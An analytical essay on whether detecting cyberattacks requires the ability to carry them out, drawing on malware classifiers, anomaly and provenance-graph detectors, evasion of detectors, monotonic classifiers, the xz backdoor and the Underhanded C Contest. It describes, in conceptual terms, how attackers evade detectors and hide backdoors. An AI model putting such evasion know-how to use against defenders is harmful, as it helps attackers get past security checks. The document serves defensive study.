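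Retraining on new examples recovers much of the lost performance. Each month, Pendlebury and colleagues retrained their better-known classifier with correct labels for the 1% of that month's apps it was least certain about. This took 709 labels over two years and raised the average F1 from 0.58 to 0.71. Labeling all 71,988 apps raised it to 0.82. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, the full set would take about 900 days and the selected apps about nine.

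This weakens the practitioner's argument that defenders must understand how attackers operate. Whoever retrains the classifier needs to know which recent files are malicious, but doesn't need to know what the attackers changed. A later section covers deliberate attempts to fool a particular classifier, which are a harder test than ordinary change over time.

### What the counterexample refutes

A classifier that detects 94% of new malware but can't produce any shows that recognizing an attack doesn't require the ability to carry it out, at least when the task is detecting malicious files. Whether that ability would help is still unknown, because there is no otherwise identical classifier that can also attack to compare it with.

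A malware classifier inherits human expertise through the labels on its training data. Anderson and Roth say that even a trained person can take a long time to decide whether a program is malicious, and that antivirus scanners encode much of this expertise. But the expertise need not include the ability to attack. Someone who runs a suspicious program in a sandbox and watches it encrypt every document can label it as ransomware without being able to write ransomware. The labels do depend on knowing what malicious programs do, so these classifiers don't show that a whole system of defense could manage without that knowledge.

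Classifiers that cannot attack are also not evidence against the need for exposure to malware. The EMBER2024 classifier was trained on about 1.3 million malicious files, and the retraining experiments suggest that recent examples are more useful than old ones. This does not prove that exposure is necessary, since anomaly detectors may work without it.

The result also applies only partly to language models. A classifier can train on a million pieces of malware without learning to write any, because its only output is a score. Training a language model to continue the same files would train it to write malware. The classifier therefore supports Ben-Moshe's suggestion that specialists train their own narrow models when a developer filters attack code out of a general model's training data, but it does not show that the filtered model itself would recognize malware.

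### Whether matching patterns counts as recognition

The evidence is against the objection that the classifier merely matches patterns and recognizes nothing, if that means it only remembers files it has seen. The EMBER2024 test set includes 2,709 files from 75 malware families that do not occur in the training set. When Joyce and colleagues mixed these files with the same 303,000 benign files as before, the classifier's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.90, where guessing would score about 0.01.

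Joyce and colleagues conclude that the classifier clearly does worse on new families, since it scored 0.997 on the full test set. But half of the full set was malware, compared with less than 1% of the new-family set, and this measure tends to fall as malware becomes rarer, so some of the drop has nothing to do with novelty. The challenge set is a more informative comparison because it uses the same benign files. The classifier scored only 0.57 on it, even though malware made up a larger share of the files and most of the files came from the same weeks as the training data. Malware from an unfamiliar family was apparently easier to detect than malware that had already evaded the antivirus products.

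New malware often behaves like older malware. Saul and colleagues had a language model write detection rules from sandbox records of known malware, and found that the rules often caught new families for this reason. Their full system, which combines such rules with a static classifier and the language model's judgment, still had an F1 of 0.975 after a year.

The objection is stronger if it means that the classifier relies on the wrong patterns. Saul and colleagues point out that high entropy is common in malware but harmless in itself. Publishers of legitimate software also compress their programs, which raises entropy. Some patterns have nothing to do with malice. Raff and colleagues describe training data whose benign files came mostly from a clean installation of Windows. Models trained on it learned to recognize "from Microsoft" instead of "benign" and failed on files from elsewhere.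 Anderson and Roth tested an older Adobe classifier that researchers suspected of the same fault, and it flagged 53% of the benign files. They could not tell whether the cause was biased training data or merely old data.

In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026), classifiers trained on EMBER-type features did much worse on a separate collection with many files whose authors had obfuscated (disguised) the code. Adding that collection to the training data made the classifiers generalize less well to another large dataset, so training on more of one kind of malware can reduce accuracy on another.

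These failures limit where a classifier can be trusted, but it still gives correct verdicts on new files, and detection requires only that. If recognition also requires some understanding of what the program does, the objection succeeds. Joyce and colleagues trained further classifiers to name a file's family and behavior. The family classifier was right 68% of the time across 2,358 families, but it did well mainly on the common ones. Averaged with equal weight for each family, it identified only 40% of a family's files. The behavior classifiers assigned labels such as "ransomware", and only about 10% of their assignments were correct, averaged over 92 labels. They would be little help to an analyst who needs to know what an intruder's program did.

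## Detecting intrusions as departures from normal behavior

Malware classifiers learn from labeled attacks, so studying them cannot show whether a detector can recognize an attack without having seen one. Anomaly detectors are a better test because they learn only what is normal.

Dorothy Denning set out the general design in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She assumed that exploiting a system's vulnerabilities requires using the system abnormally, so defenders could find intrusions by looking for abnormal use. She intended her model to work for any system and any type of intrusion, without information about particular flaws.

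In Denning's model, the computer keeps an audit record of each action, and the detector summarizes these records in profiles. A profile might hold the average number of files a user opens in a session and the standard deviation, which measures how much the number usually varies. If the average is 40 and the standard deviation is 10, a detector that allows four standard deviations flags any session with more than 80 files. At most 1/16 of normal sessions can be that far from the average, whatever the distribution, because of Chebyshev's inequality. The detector might catch a thief who logs in with a stolen password and copies a customer list.

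### A profile of a program's system calls

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled programs instead of users. A program has to ask the operating system to open a file or start another program, and these requests are known as system calls. The researchers expected the order of calls to be fairly regular over short stretches, because a program's code seldom changes. Their example of a normal run has eight calls:

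open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

The system call mmap places a file in memory, and getrlimit returns how much of a resource the program may use. The detector records which calls came one, two and three places after each call.

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
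| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | none |

Suppose that in a later run the fourth call is open instead of mmap:

open, read, mmap, open, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

The detector pairs each call with each of the next three, or with as many as remain, which gives 18 pairs. Four of these pairs are not in the profile: open three places after open, open two places after read, open directly after open, and getrlimit two places after open. The mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

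Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 artificial messages that covered as many normal variations as possible, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 entries in the profile. Then they ran known attacks. Using sequences of six calls, they found mismatch rates between 0.3% and 4.2% for successful intrusions into sendmail and a printing program, and rates of 0.4% and 1.7% for two failed attempts. The detector picked out attacks without having been given any examples of them, so the strong claim that recognition requires exposure is false for intrusions of this kind.

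The normal messages could not produce any mismatches, because the researchers had built the profile from them. They had not yet tried the method on a mail server in regular use. They also tested a harmless fault in which two accounts forward their mail to each other endlessly. Its mismatch rate was 1.8%, higher than the rates for two of the successful attacks. A threshold low enough to catch every attack would therefore also have flagged the fault.

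The researchers expected their method to miss an intruder who uses someone else's account. They also expected it to miss attacks that take a file before the program has restricted access to it, because the program then makes its usual calls. Attackers can also deliberately imitate normal behavior, as the next section describes.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Axelsson analyzed this problem for a small installation with a few tens of workstations in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He assumed 1,000,000 audit records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting about 10 records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions.

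Let I mean that an event is an intrusion and A that the detector raises an alarm. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is genuine:

$P(I \mid A) = \dfrac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)}$

P(I) is 2/100,000, or 0.00002. Suppose the detector catches 99% of intrusions and flags 1% of harmless events. Then:

$P(I \mid A) = \dfrac{0.00002 \times 0.99}{0.00002 \times 0.99 + 0.99998 \times 0.01} \approx 0.002$

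Each day the detector raises about two genuine alarms and 1,000 false ones. Researchers often report results for malware classifiers at a false positive rate of 1%, which would be far too high here.

The share of a detector's alarms that are genuine depends much more on its false positive rate than on how many intrusions it catches. Axelsson found that a detector that catches every intrusion must flag no more than about one harmless event in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false positive rate, 58% of its alarms are still genuine. But if it flags one harmless event in 1,000, only 2% are genuine, even if it catches every intrusion.

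He then compared this requirement with published results. Conventional anomaly detectors raised false alarms at least ten times too often. A statistical model of system-call sequences came close to meeting the requirement, as did the best signature-based detector in a test for DARPA, the US defense research agency. Other signature-based detectors did much worse, so building a detector from known attacks is not enough to meet the requirement. In the same test, detection rates fell sharply on attacks new to the detectors.

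### What false alarms do to analysts

Axelsson thought that a guard who hears mostly false alarms would learn to ignore every alarm. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested the effect on 52 volunteers, recruited from computing-related mailing lists, security courses and the IT security office at a US university. They played junior analysts who had to decide which alarms to pass on to a senior colleague. Each alarm concerned a user who had apparently logged in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time between logins. The logins often had an innocent explanation, such as a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be somewhere else.

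Each participant judged 50 such alarms. Half of the alarms shown to one group were false, compared with 86% for the other group. The analysis left out one participant who failed an attention check.

| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of genuine alarms passed on | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Share of passed-on alarms that were genuine (precision) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Minutes taken | 13.4 | 18.8 |

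The groups did not differ significantly in how many genuine alarms they caught, so there was no sign that participants had started ignoring alarms. The paper treats the drop in precision as a loss of accuracy, but most of the drop comes from the higher proportion of false alarms, as in Axelsson's arithmetic. On average, the first group passed on 78% of genuine alarms and roughly 20% of false ones. At those rates, someone given 7 genuine and 43 false alarms would have a precision of about 0.39, close to the second group's. The extra time is better evidence that false alarms change how people work.

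An hour in a computer lab is also a weak test of whether people eventually stop paying attention. The paper cites an earlier experiment with phishing emails in which detection got worse, but only when 99% of the emails were harmless. Real detection systems often have false alarm rates above 90%, and some reach 99%.

### Unusual does not mean malicious

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why machine learning had succeeded in areas such as product recommendation while hardly anyone used it to find attacks in network traffic. Part of their answer was that machine learning is better at finding things similar to its examples than things unlike them. A spam filter trains on both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector trains only on normal activity, so it would need a complete picture of what is normal to treat everything else as an attack. Network traffic varies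 so much, even over short periods, that nobody has such a picture. Mistakes also have worse consequences, since a shopper can ignore a poor recommendation, but an analyst has to investigate a false alarm, and a missed attack can do serious damage.

They also described a "semantic gap": a detector reports that some activity is unlike what came before, but its operator wants to know whether it is an attack. The answer may depend on local rules, since file-sharing traffic that is normal at a university may be forbidden at a bank. It may also take an investigation. An engineer discovered the xz backdoor, covered in a later section, after noticing that logins were slightly slow, but slow logins usually have an ordinary cause.

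Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to target a specific kind of attack and to understand why the chosen features should reveal it. They did not conclude that machine learning was unsuitable, but following their advice requires knowing how the attack works before giving the detector any data.

### Detectors that learn from provenance graphs

Much recent research uses provenance graphs, which record how programs, files and network connections on a computer affect one another. Each of these is a node, and each system call between two of them is a link. Researchers test their detectors mostly on recordings from DARPA exercises in which teams simulated long, stealthy intrusions alongside ordinary work.

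In *Orthrus*, Jiang, Bilot and colleagues (2025) counted 41 to 123 malicious nodes in each of six such recordings, which contain 111,394 to 3.1 million nodes each. The share of nodes that are malicious ranges from about 1 in 2,700 to 1 in 25,000, so the base-rate problem is nearly as severe as in Axelsson's example.

The detector Orthrus learns only from harmless activity, recorded as a graph in which system calls link nodes such as programs and files. It converts the nodes' names into numbers, combines each node's numbers with those of its recent neighbors, and predicts the type of system call linking two nodes. A poor prediction gives both nodes a high anomaly score. Orthrus keeps the nodes that score higher than anything in a separate set of harmless data, divides them into two clusters, and reports the more abnormal one. It then traces causes and effects through the graph to reconstruct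 the attack.

A simpler detector called Velox makes the same kind of prediction from the text attached to the two nodes, without using information from their neighbors. In *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bilot and Pasquier (2025) report being surprised that it matched Orthrus while using far fewer computing resources. *Sometimes Simpler is Better* (2025) compares this simple network with eight earlier systems and reports that it achieves state-of-the-art detection on five of seven DARPA datasets.

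Other systems add a language model. *OCR-APT* (2025) uses anomaly detection to find suspicious parts of the graph and a language model to reconstruct the story of the attack. The false alarm counts vary enormously. Wizwand's *Attack Detection on DARPA E3 CADETS*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, gives these figures for a recording with 68 malicious nodes and 268,085 harmless ones:

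| Detector | Malicious nodes flagged | Harmless nodes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Orthrus | 10 | 0 |
| Kairos | 0 | 9 |
| Flash | 13 | 2,381 |
| MAGIC | 63 | 79,766 |
| OCR-APT | 53 | 83,779 |
| ThreaTrace | 61 | 252,117 |

Orthrus misses most of the malicious nodes, but an analyst may need only one correct alarm to start investigating an attack. ThreaTrace flags about 94% of all nodes, so its alarms give an analyst almost no help in finding the malicious ones.

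### How evaluation changes the results

These counts depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) ran ThreaTrace's own code on the same DARPA host for *Where the Numbers Come From*, and it raised only 994 alarms. Its reported precision was 0.938, although only seven of those alarms were for nodes on its creators' list of 12,852 malicious nodes. The scoring rule counted a listed node as detected if there was an alarm within two links of it, so the 994 alarms were counted as 12,847 detections.

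Orthrus and Velox have a different problem, which is that their released code uses scores on the test attacks to choose among the versions of a model produced during training. Moon and colleagues measured the effect on attack detection precision, which is 1 if a detector finds at least one node of every attack without any false alarms. Choosing the last version instead, which doesn't use the attacks, lowered the average score by 0.16 to 0.33 in four configurations of 40 models each, but the ranking of the detectors stayed the same.

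*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) compared learned detectors with a plain list of the program names and file paths seen in training. Flagging anything not on the list matched or beat the learned detectors on key measures across four DARPA datasets. On Theia, one of the four, which has richer records, a more elaborate model was clearly better than the other learned systems at ranking and recovering malicious nodes.

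A list of familiar names contains no information about attacks, so its success is further evidence that detection can work without exposure to attacks. Its success may also mean that the tests are too easy. Bilot and Pasquier cite work showing that the harmless activity in the DARPA recordings is partly synthetic and that the attacks are too conspicuous. On a real office computer, new programs and files appear all the time for innocent reasons.

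### Where knowledge of attacks comes back in

Designers of anomaly detectors use their knowledge of attacks to decide what to measure. Denning expected a break-in attempt to produce many wrong passwords, and a virus to rewrite many program files. Forrest and colleagues monitored programs with special privileges because these can do the most harm, and tracked system calls because a program needs them to cause damage. These choices require a general idea of how attacks work, but not the ability to write an exploit.

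A detector can set its threshold without examples of attacks, as Orthrus and Velox do, by taking the highest score in a sample of harmless data. But the number of false alarms then depends on the size of the sample. If harmless scores in the test follow the same pattern as those in the sample, a harmless node's score exceeds the highest of N sample scores with probability 1/(N + 1). With 300,000 harmless nodes to judge, a sample of 100,000 leads to about three false alarms and a sample of 1,000 to about 300. When Moon and colleagues reduced the sample for one model, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464.

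This rule also doesn't show how many attacks the detector will miss, so someone has to test it on attacks to find out. Guerra and colleagues trained their model without attack labels but used a separate set of attacks to choose which version to keep, because a model can continue to improve at its training task after its detection of attacks has peaked.

Interpreting an alarm can take more knowledge than any other step in detection. *SoK* (2025) presents OmniSec, which gives a language model attack descriptions, threat intelligence and information about harmless behavior, and reports that it outperformed earlier detectors on public benchmarks. A model trained without material about attacks could presumably still learn what is normal on a network, but it might need someone to supply that material before it could explain an alarm.

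A short guide is enough for people to judge some alarms. The volunteers who judged suspicious logins had a playbook with rules of thumb, typical travel times and a level of concern for each location, and they practiced on five examples. The group that saw equal numbers of genuine and false alarms was right about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

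## Detection when attackers change their methods to avoid it

Most of the attacks in the tests described so far were not designed to fool the detector being tested. An attacker who knows how a detector works can keep changing an attack until the detector misses it. Even if a detector can recognize today's attacks without a model of the attacker, it may need one to keep detecting attacks as attackers change them.

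### Attacks that imitate normal behavior

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied pH, a later version of the system-call detector by Forrest and colleagues. They modified an existing attack program so that it still worked but made only system-call sequences that pH accepted as normal. They call this a mimicry attack. They assumed that the attacker knew pH's rules and could predict most of its profile because the same software behaves similarly on similar computers.

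Wagner and Soto compare security to chess, where a player has to anticipate the opponent's moves. They also note that cryptographers expect people to become expert at breaking codes before designing them. This version of the practitioner's argument applies to people who design detectors, not to analysts who respond to alarms.

### A game between a spam filter and a spammer

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, put a model of the attacker into the detector itself. They treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer changes messages to get the most benefit at the least cost. The spammer's expected payoff is

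$\sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,[\,u(C(A(x)),y) - W(x,A(x))\,]$

Here x is a message, y is its true class (spam or legitimate), and P(x,y) is how often that combination occurs. A(x) is the message after the spammer's changes, which don't affect legitimate messages. C classifies A(x) as spam or legitimate, u is what the spammer gains from that classification, and W is what the spammer loses by making the changes. If getting a message through is worth 20 and each added word subtracts 1, the spammer will add up to about 20 words.

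Dalvi and colleagues tested filters against a spammer who added words to avoid detection, using 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. An ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the spammer added words and all 481 afterwards. A filter that calculated how the spammer would disguise each message missed only 93. False positives also fell from two to none.

The improvement depends on the spammer behaving as predicted. Dalvi and colleagues explain that false positives fell because a spammer is unlikely to send a message unaltered. By the same reasoning, their filter would let through obvious spam from a spammer who could easily have disguised it but didn't. They also assumed that each side knew the other's costs and gains and that the spammer knew the filter's model. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the filter perfectly.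 That assumption is at least cautious, but a wrong guess about the spammer's costs could leave the filter unprepared.

### Preparing for the worst change

A more cautious approach is to prepare for every change the attacker could make, without predicting which one the attacker will choose. The designer picks the detector with the smallest total loss when the attacker makes the most damaging change to each malicious file:

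$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x' \in T(x_i)} L(f_\theta(x'), y_i)$

The detector $f_\theta$ has adjustable settings θ. There are n training files, and file $x_i$ has the correct label $y_i$. $T(x_i)$ is the set of versions an attacker could make of the file, including the original. The loss L measures how bad a wrong verdict is. The inner maximum finds the version of each file that causes the greatest loss, and the outer minimum finds the settings that keep the total of these losses as low as possible. For a harmless file, T contains only the file itself, because its author isn't trying to fool the detector.

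In an invented set of 100 malicious and 100 harmless PDF documents, 95 of the malicious ones have no author name and 85 run a script when opened. Of the harmless ones, two have no author name and five run a script. An attacker can add an author name in seconds, but removing the script would stop the attack. The designer has to choose between flagging documents with no author name and flagging documents that run a script, with a loss of 1 for every error.

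| Flag a document if it | Errors before evasion | Errors in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Has no author name | 5 missed + 2 false alarms = 7 | 100 missed + 2 false alarms = 102 |
| Runs a script when opened | 15 missed + 5 false alarms = 20 | 15 missed + 5 false alarms = 20 |

Ordinary training would yield the author rule, while training with the robust objective yields the script rule. When nobody is trying to evade detection, the script rule misses ten more attacks and raises three more false alarms than the author rule.

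The result depends entirely on T. If attackers found a way to do the same harm without a script, the script rule could miss all 100 malicious documents.

### Which changes keep an attack working

Specifying which changes an attacker can make takes knowledge of attacks. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) distinguishes between changing the list of features a detector uses to describe a file and changing the file itself. Someone can alter any number in the list, but there may be no working file that matches the result. For example, adding an object to a PDF also makes the file larger, so an attacker can't increase the object count alone.

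*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) applies that paper's four constraints to Android apps. The attacker must be able to make the change, the app must still do its malicious work, the result must look plausible, and the change must survive any processing the defender does before classifying the app. A sandbox can help check whether one altered file still works, but describing every change that would leave it working takes a general understanding of what malware needs to function.

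### Training on evasive samples

A defender can avoid writing such a description by using adversarial training, which adds generated evasive samples to the training data. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested this on detectors of malicious PDFs. The samples came from EvadeML, a program that randomly changes a malicious PDF and favors versions that look less suspicious to the detector but still behave maliciously in a sandbox. Because the process was automatic, it required no skill at writing exploits, only working malware to start from.

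The researchers ran EvadeML on 40 malicious files, retrained the detector on the results, and repeated the process for up to ten rounds. They then measured how many of 100 other malicious files EvadeML could not disguise. They also tried a less demanding method that alters only the lists of features and produces no actual malware.

| Training | SL2013 detector | Hidost detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16% | 2% |
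| Evasive PDFs from EvadeML | 96% | 98% |
| Altered feature lists | 62% | 70% |
| Altered feature lists, conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% |

Training on EvadeML's files hardly affected accuracy on ordinary documents. But the protection did not extend to MalGAN, a different attack that adds features of harmless files to malicious ones. In most cases, MalGAN's success rate against the retrained detectors was 100%. However, Tong and colleagues applied it to feature lists and did not build the PDFs. A defender who can produce one kind of evasion may therefore get a detector that resists only that kind.

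### Features that attackers cannot shed

The last row of the table relies on conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the attack. To find them, Tong and colleagues deleted the parts of malicious PDFs one at a time and ran each altered file in a sandbox. If deleting a part stopped the malicious behavior, they tried replacing it with one from a harmless file instead. If that also stopped the behavior, the corresponding feature counted as conserved for that file. Combining the results from many files left eight conserved features out of SL2013's 6,087.

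When the researchers retrained the detectors on altered feature lists but kept the conserved features fixed, the detectors also resisted MalGAN completely. Training with a partial description of the attacker's limits therefore protected against more kinds of attack than training on samples from one powerful attack. This evidence comes from one file format and old detectors.

Conserved features alone are not enough for detection. A version of SL2013 that used only its eight conserved features resisted EvadeML every time, but it missed 11% of ordinary malicious files at a false positive rate of 4%. At that rate, most alarms would be false wherever malicious files are rare. Some conserved features, such as having pages, are also common in harmless documents.

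The list of conserved features can also be wrong. Tong and colleagues designed an attack that exploited a fault in how another detector, PDFRate, read PDFs. A version of PDFRate that used only conserved features caught none of the altered files, while one that used all the features and was retrained with the conserved ones held fixed caught 98%.

### Monotonic classifiers

Some features of a program are easy to change in only one direction. Anyone can remove a publisher's digital signature from a program, but a malware author would struggle to get one from Microsoft. A program can easily open extra files, but ransomware can't avoid opening the files it encrypts.

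Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a detector around this asymmetry. They went through 13 categories of features and asked which changes would be cheap and would leave the malware working. They kept all or part of eight categories and defined each feature so that attackers could easily change it only from 0 to 1. For example, "lacks a signature from this trusted publisher" is 1 if the signature is missing. They then trained a monotonic classifier, whose score can never fall when a feature rises:

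if $x_i \le x'_i$ for every feature i, then $f(x) \le f(x')$

If the classifier flags a file, it will still flag it after any number of these easy changes. Nobody has to generate an evasive sample to establish this.

However, the monotonic classifier must ignore much of the evidence that a file is harmless. In tests on Windows programs at five dates, it detected an average of 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary classifier using all the features detected 74.6% at 0.9%. Incer and colleagues also tested a combination that flagged a file if either classifier did. It detected 73% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. Its monotonic part caught 56% of malware, and attackers limited to easy changes could not disguise those files.

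A monotonic detector can still go out of date. The monotonic classifier trained on data up to March 2013 detected 57% of malware at first, with 1.0% false positives. On files from June 2014, it detected 44%, with 4.6% false positives. The guarantee covers disguised versions of malware that the classifier already detects, so defenders still need recent examples.

A similar method works on records of what a program does. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) proposes models in which a new line in a program's log can never make the program look less suspicious, so adding harmless-looking activity can't hide malicious activity. This addresses part of the mimicry problem, but an attacker might also replace the suspicious actions themselves.

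### Recent results on Android

Herzog and colleagues tested both kinds of defense on 224,965 Google Play apps dated 2021 to 2024. They trained the detectors on the first year of apps, then gave them 400 newly labeled apps each month. An attacker who knew everything about each detector added up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious app. The researchers used precomputed changes to the apps' features from the added code rather than building every app.

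The attacker disguised at least 95.7% of the malware caught by each existing non-monotonic detector except one, for which the figure was 64.4%. The attacker never succeeded against a monotonic detector.

The researchers' own monotonic detector, MalSets, gives every feature a set of scores and keeps only the highest score of each type across all features. It then adds these up using non-negative weights. Suppose a malicious feature scores 3 and each harmless feature scores −1. If the attacker adds four harmless features, the sum of all the scores falls to −1, but the highest score is still 3.

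The table compares five detectors, including one like MalSets but without the monotonic constraint. "Evaded" is the share of detected malware that the attacker disguised. In the last two columns, the attacker altered all malware from January 2022 onward, and the detectors could learn from the altered apps.

| Detector | F1, no attack | Evaded | F1, learning from altered apps | Evaded, learning from altered apps |
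|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (2014) | 0.31 | 100% | 0.00 | 100% |
| DRMD (2026) | 0.44 | 100% | 0.32 | 26% |
| MalSets without the constraint | 0.48 | 97% | 0.37 | 25% |
| Monotonic decision trees | 0.24 | 0% | 0.24 | 0% |
| MalSets | 0.38 | 0% | 0.38 | 0% |

Learning from altered apps helped the newer detectors considerably, and the unconstrained version of MalSets almost matched MalSets itself. But the unconstrained version's F1 fell to 0.30 when the attacker kept altering apps until they were also unlikely to be among the apps that analysts labeled. If few attackers adapt, the unconstrained version is the better choice, because it performs much better on unaltered malware.

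### What a guarantee covers

Other methods certify that a detector will withstand changes up to a given size. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) classify many randomly altered versions of a file's features and take the majority verdict. If the majority is large enough, a statistical calculation guarantees that no change within a certain size will reverse that verdict. This requires less knowledge of attacks, but the size of a change is a poor guide to whether malware still works. Tong and colleagues point out that an attacker can add a lot of inactive code without affecting what a program does, while removing one small part may break it.

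A monotonic detector can withstand a change of any size, but only if the change is of the expected kind. MalSets's guarantee covers only additions, and Herzog and colleagues did not test removing or disguising malicious features. Microsoft likewise notes that an attacker has to remove malicious features to evade a monotonic model.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design (2025)* proves that any detector robust to a specified set of changes can be rewritten as a monotonic classifier, given suitable processing of the features. So even a detector made robust through adversarial training has an implicit ordering of what attackers can and cannot change. Lasting detection seems to need a model of the attacker's limits, but that model can be a list, without any way of carrying out an attack.

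Incer and colleagues' classifier shows that a description of the attacker's limits can replace the ability to attack when someone builds a detector. That ability matters more for checking whether the description is correct. Wagner and Soto exposed pH's weakness by attacking it, and Tong and colleagues did the same with PDFRate. However, the person who builds the detector need not be the one who attacks it. Tong and colleagues tested their detectors with EvadeML, a program other researchers had written.

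## Recognizing malicious code written to look innocent

A reviewer reads code contributed to a software project before the project accepts it. A malicious contributor usually wants to plant a backdoor, a hidden function that gives access to anyone who knows how to trigger it. Backdoors are hard for the reviewer to recognize because they may contain no recognizable flaw. Practitioners can argue that a reviewer has to be able to imagine a trick to spot it.

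### How the xz backdoor got in

xz Utils is a free set of compression tools. Nearly 30,000 packages for Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of Linux, used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Lasse Collin maintained it as what he called "an unpaid hobby project". *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how someone using the name Jia Tan came to share control of the project with him.

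Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch (a proposed change) in October 2021, and useful ones followed. In the spring of 2022, two people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens began complaining that Collin was too slow and urging him to hand over the project. Both were probably invented, since many of the email addresses in the campaign appear nowhere else on the internet. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a first release. That month Jia Tan also arranged to receive the bug reports from Google's free fuzzing service.

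In February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor in two parts. Most of it was in two files that looked like compressed test data. The project's notes had long explained that many test files had no source code because people had made them by hand, so nobody expected to be able to read them. The other part was a small addition to a script that helps build the program. This script was in the archive that Linux distributors download but not in the public code repository, so someone who read only the repository could not have seen how the hidden code was activated.

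On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads xz's library indirectly. On those systems, the backdoor, catalogued as CVE-2024-3094, would have let the attacker run any command without logging in.

### How Andres Freund found it

Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported noticing odd symptoms over several weeks. Remote logins were using a lot of processor time, and Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, was reporting errors. He measured a failed login at 0.8 seconds with the new version of xz and 0.3 seconds without it.

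To notice this, Freund had to know roughly how a login normally performs and care enough to find out why this one was different, but he didn't need to suspect an attack. He said he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer (someone who works out what a program does without its source code).

But other people had seen one of the same symptoms without finding the backdoor. Red Hat's versions of Linux began showing Valgrind errors on March 4, more than three weeks before Freund's discovery. Jia Tan published a false fix on March 8 and changed the hidden files the next day to remove the real cause. The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* calls the false fix an effective misdirection. A trusted maintainer could explain the symptom away, but anyone who had considered that the maintainer might be lying would have had a reason to keep looking.

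Explaining the backdoor took more specialized knowledge than noticing it. Freund recorded which instructions the login program executed with the backdoor active and inactive, found where the two recordings diverged, and examined the program there with a debugger. He found that the injected code took over a function the login program uses to check a user's key. This analysis required a good understanding of how Linux loads programs and connects them to libraries. It was harder because the backdoor stayed inactive under some debugging tools.

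Freund published his warning without yet knowing what the code checked for before granting access. He inferred from its position in the login process that it probably allowed some form of unauthorized access. He had already traced it to a disguised script that unpacked hidden code from test files, and it is hard to think of an honest reason for that. An investigator can therefore conclude that code is malicious without fully understanding what it does, let alone being able to write it.

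Checking where the files came from could also have exposed the attack. Release archives normally contain some build scripts that are not in the repository, so the extra script was not suspicious in itself. But an automatic comparison would have shown that its contents differed from the usual copy. After the discovery, Arch Linux switched to building xz directly from the repository.

### The Underhanded C Contest

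The xz attacker hid code where people were unlikely to read it. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to write malicious code that looks innocent even to a careful reader. The 2015 contest received more than 40 entries, according to its organizer's report, *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016).

The task that year concerned a fictional disarmament treaty. Inspectors scan a warhead to confirm that it contains fissile material such as plutonium, and a program compares the scan with a reference. Because the scans are secret, the program outputs only "yes" or "no". Contestants had to write a comparison that worked properly except under special conditions, which the inspected country could create to pass off a fake warhead as real.

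Linus Åkesson won with about 60 lines of code that compare the scans by a standard method. Two of the files get the definition of the same type name from different places, so one stores each number in the scan as 8 bytes and the other reads it as 4. The comparison therefore covers only the first half of the scan, and it distorts the numbers so that large and small readings look similar. A country could remove most of a warhead's plutonium and still pass an earlier check on total energy by adding something that gives strong readings in the second half. Craver wrote that if a reader misses the mismatch, nothing else in the code looks suspicious.

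The judges first read each entry without its author's explanation. But they knew that every entry contained a trick and what the trick had to achieve, whereas an ordinary reviewer knows neither. Craver does not say how many tricks the judges found unaided. So the contest shows that people can write such code, but not how often reviewers would miss it.

Craver's comments show what made the judges suspicious. About a third of the entries relied on a special value called "not a number", which makes comparisons come out false. Some of these divided by a number without checking that it wasn't zero, which experienced C programmers notice at once. Another entry copied the data into an elaborate structure when a simple loop would have done. Noticing these things takes knowledge of how people normally write C, although having seen the "not a number" trick before would help.

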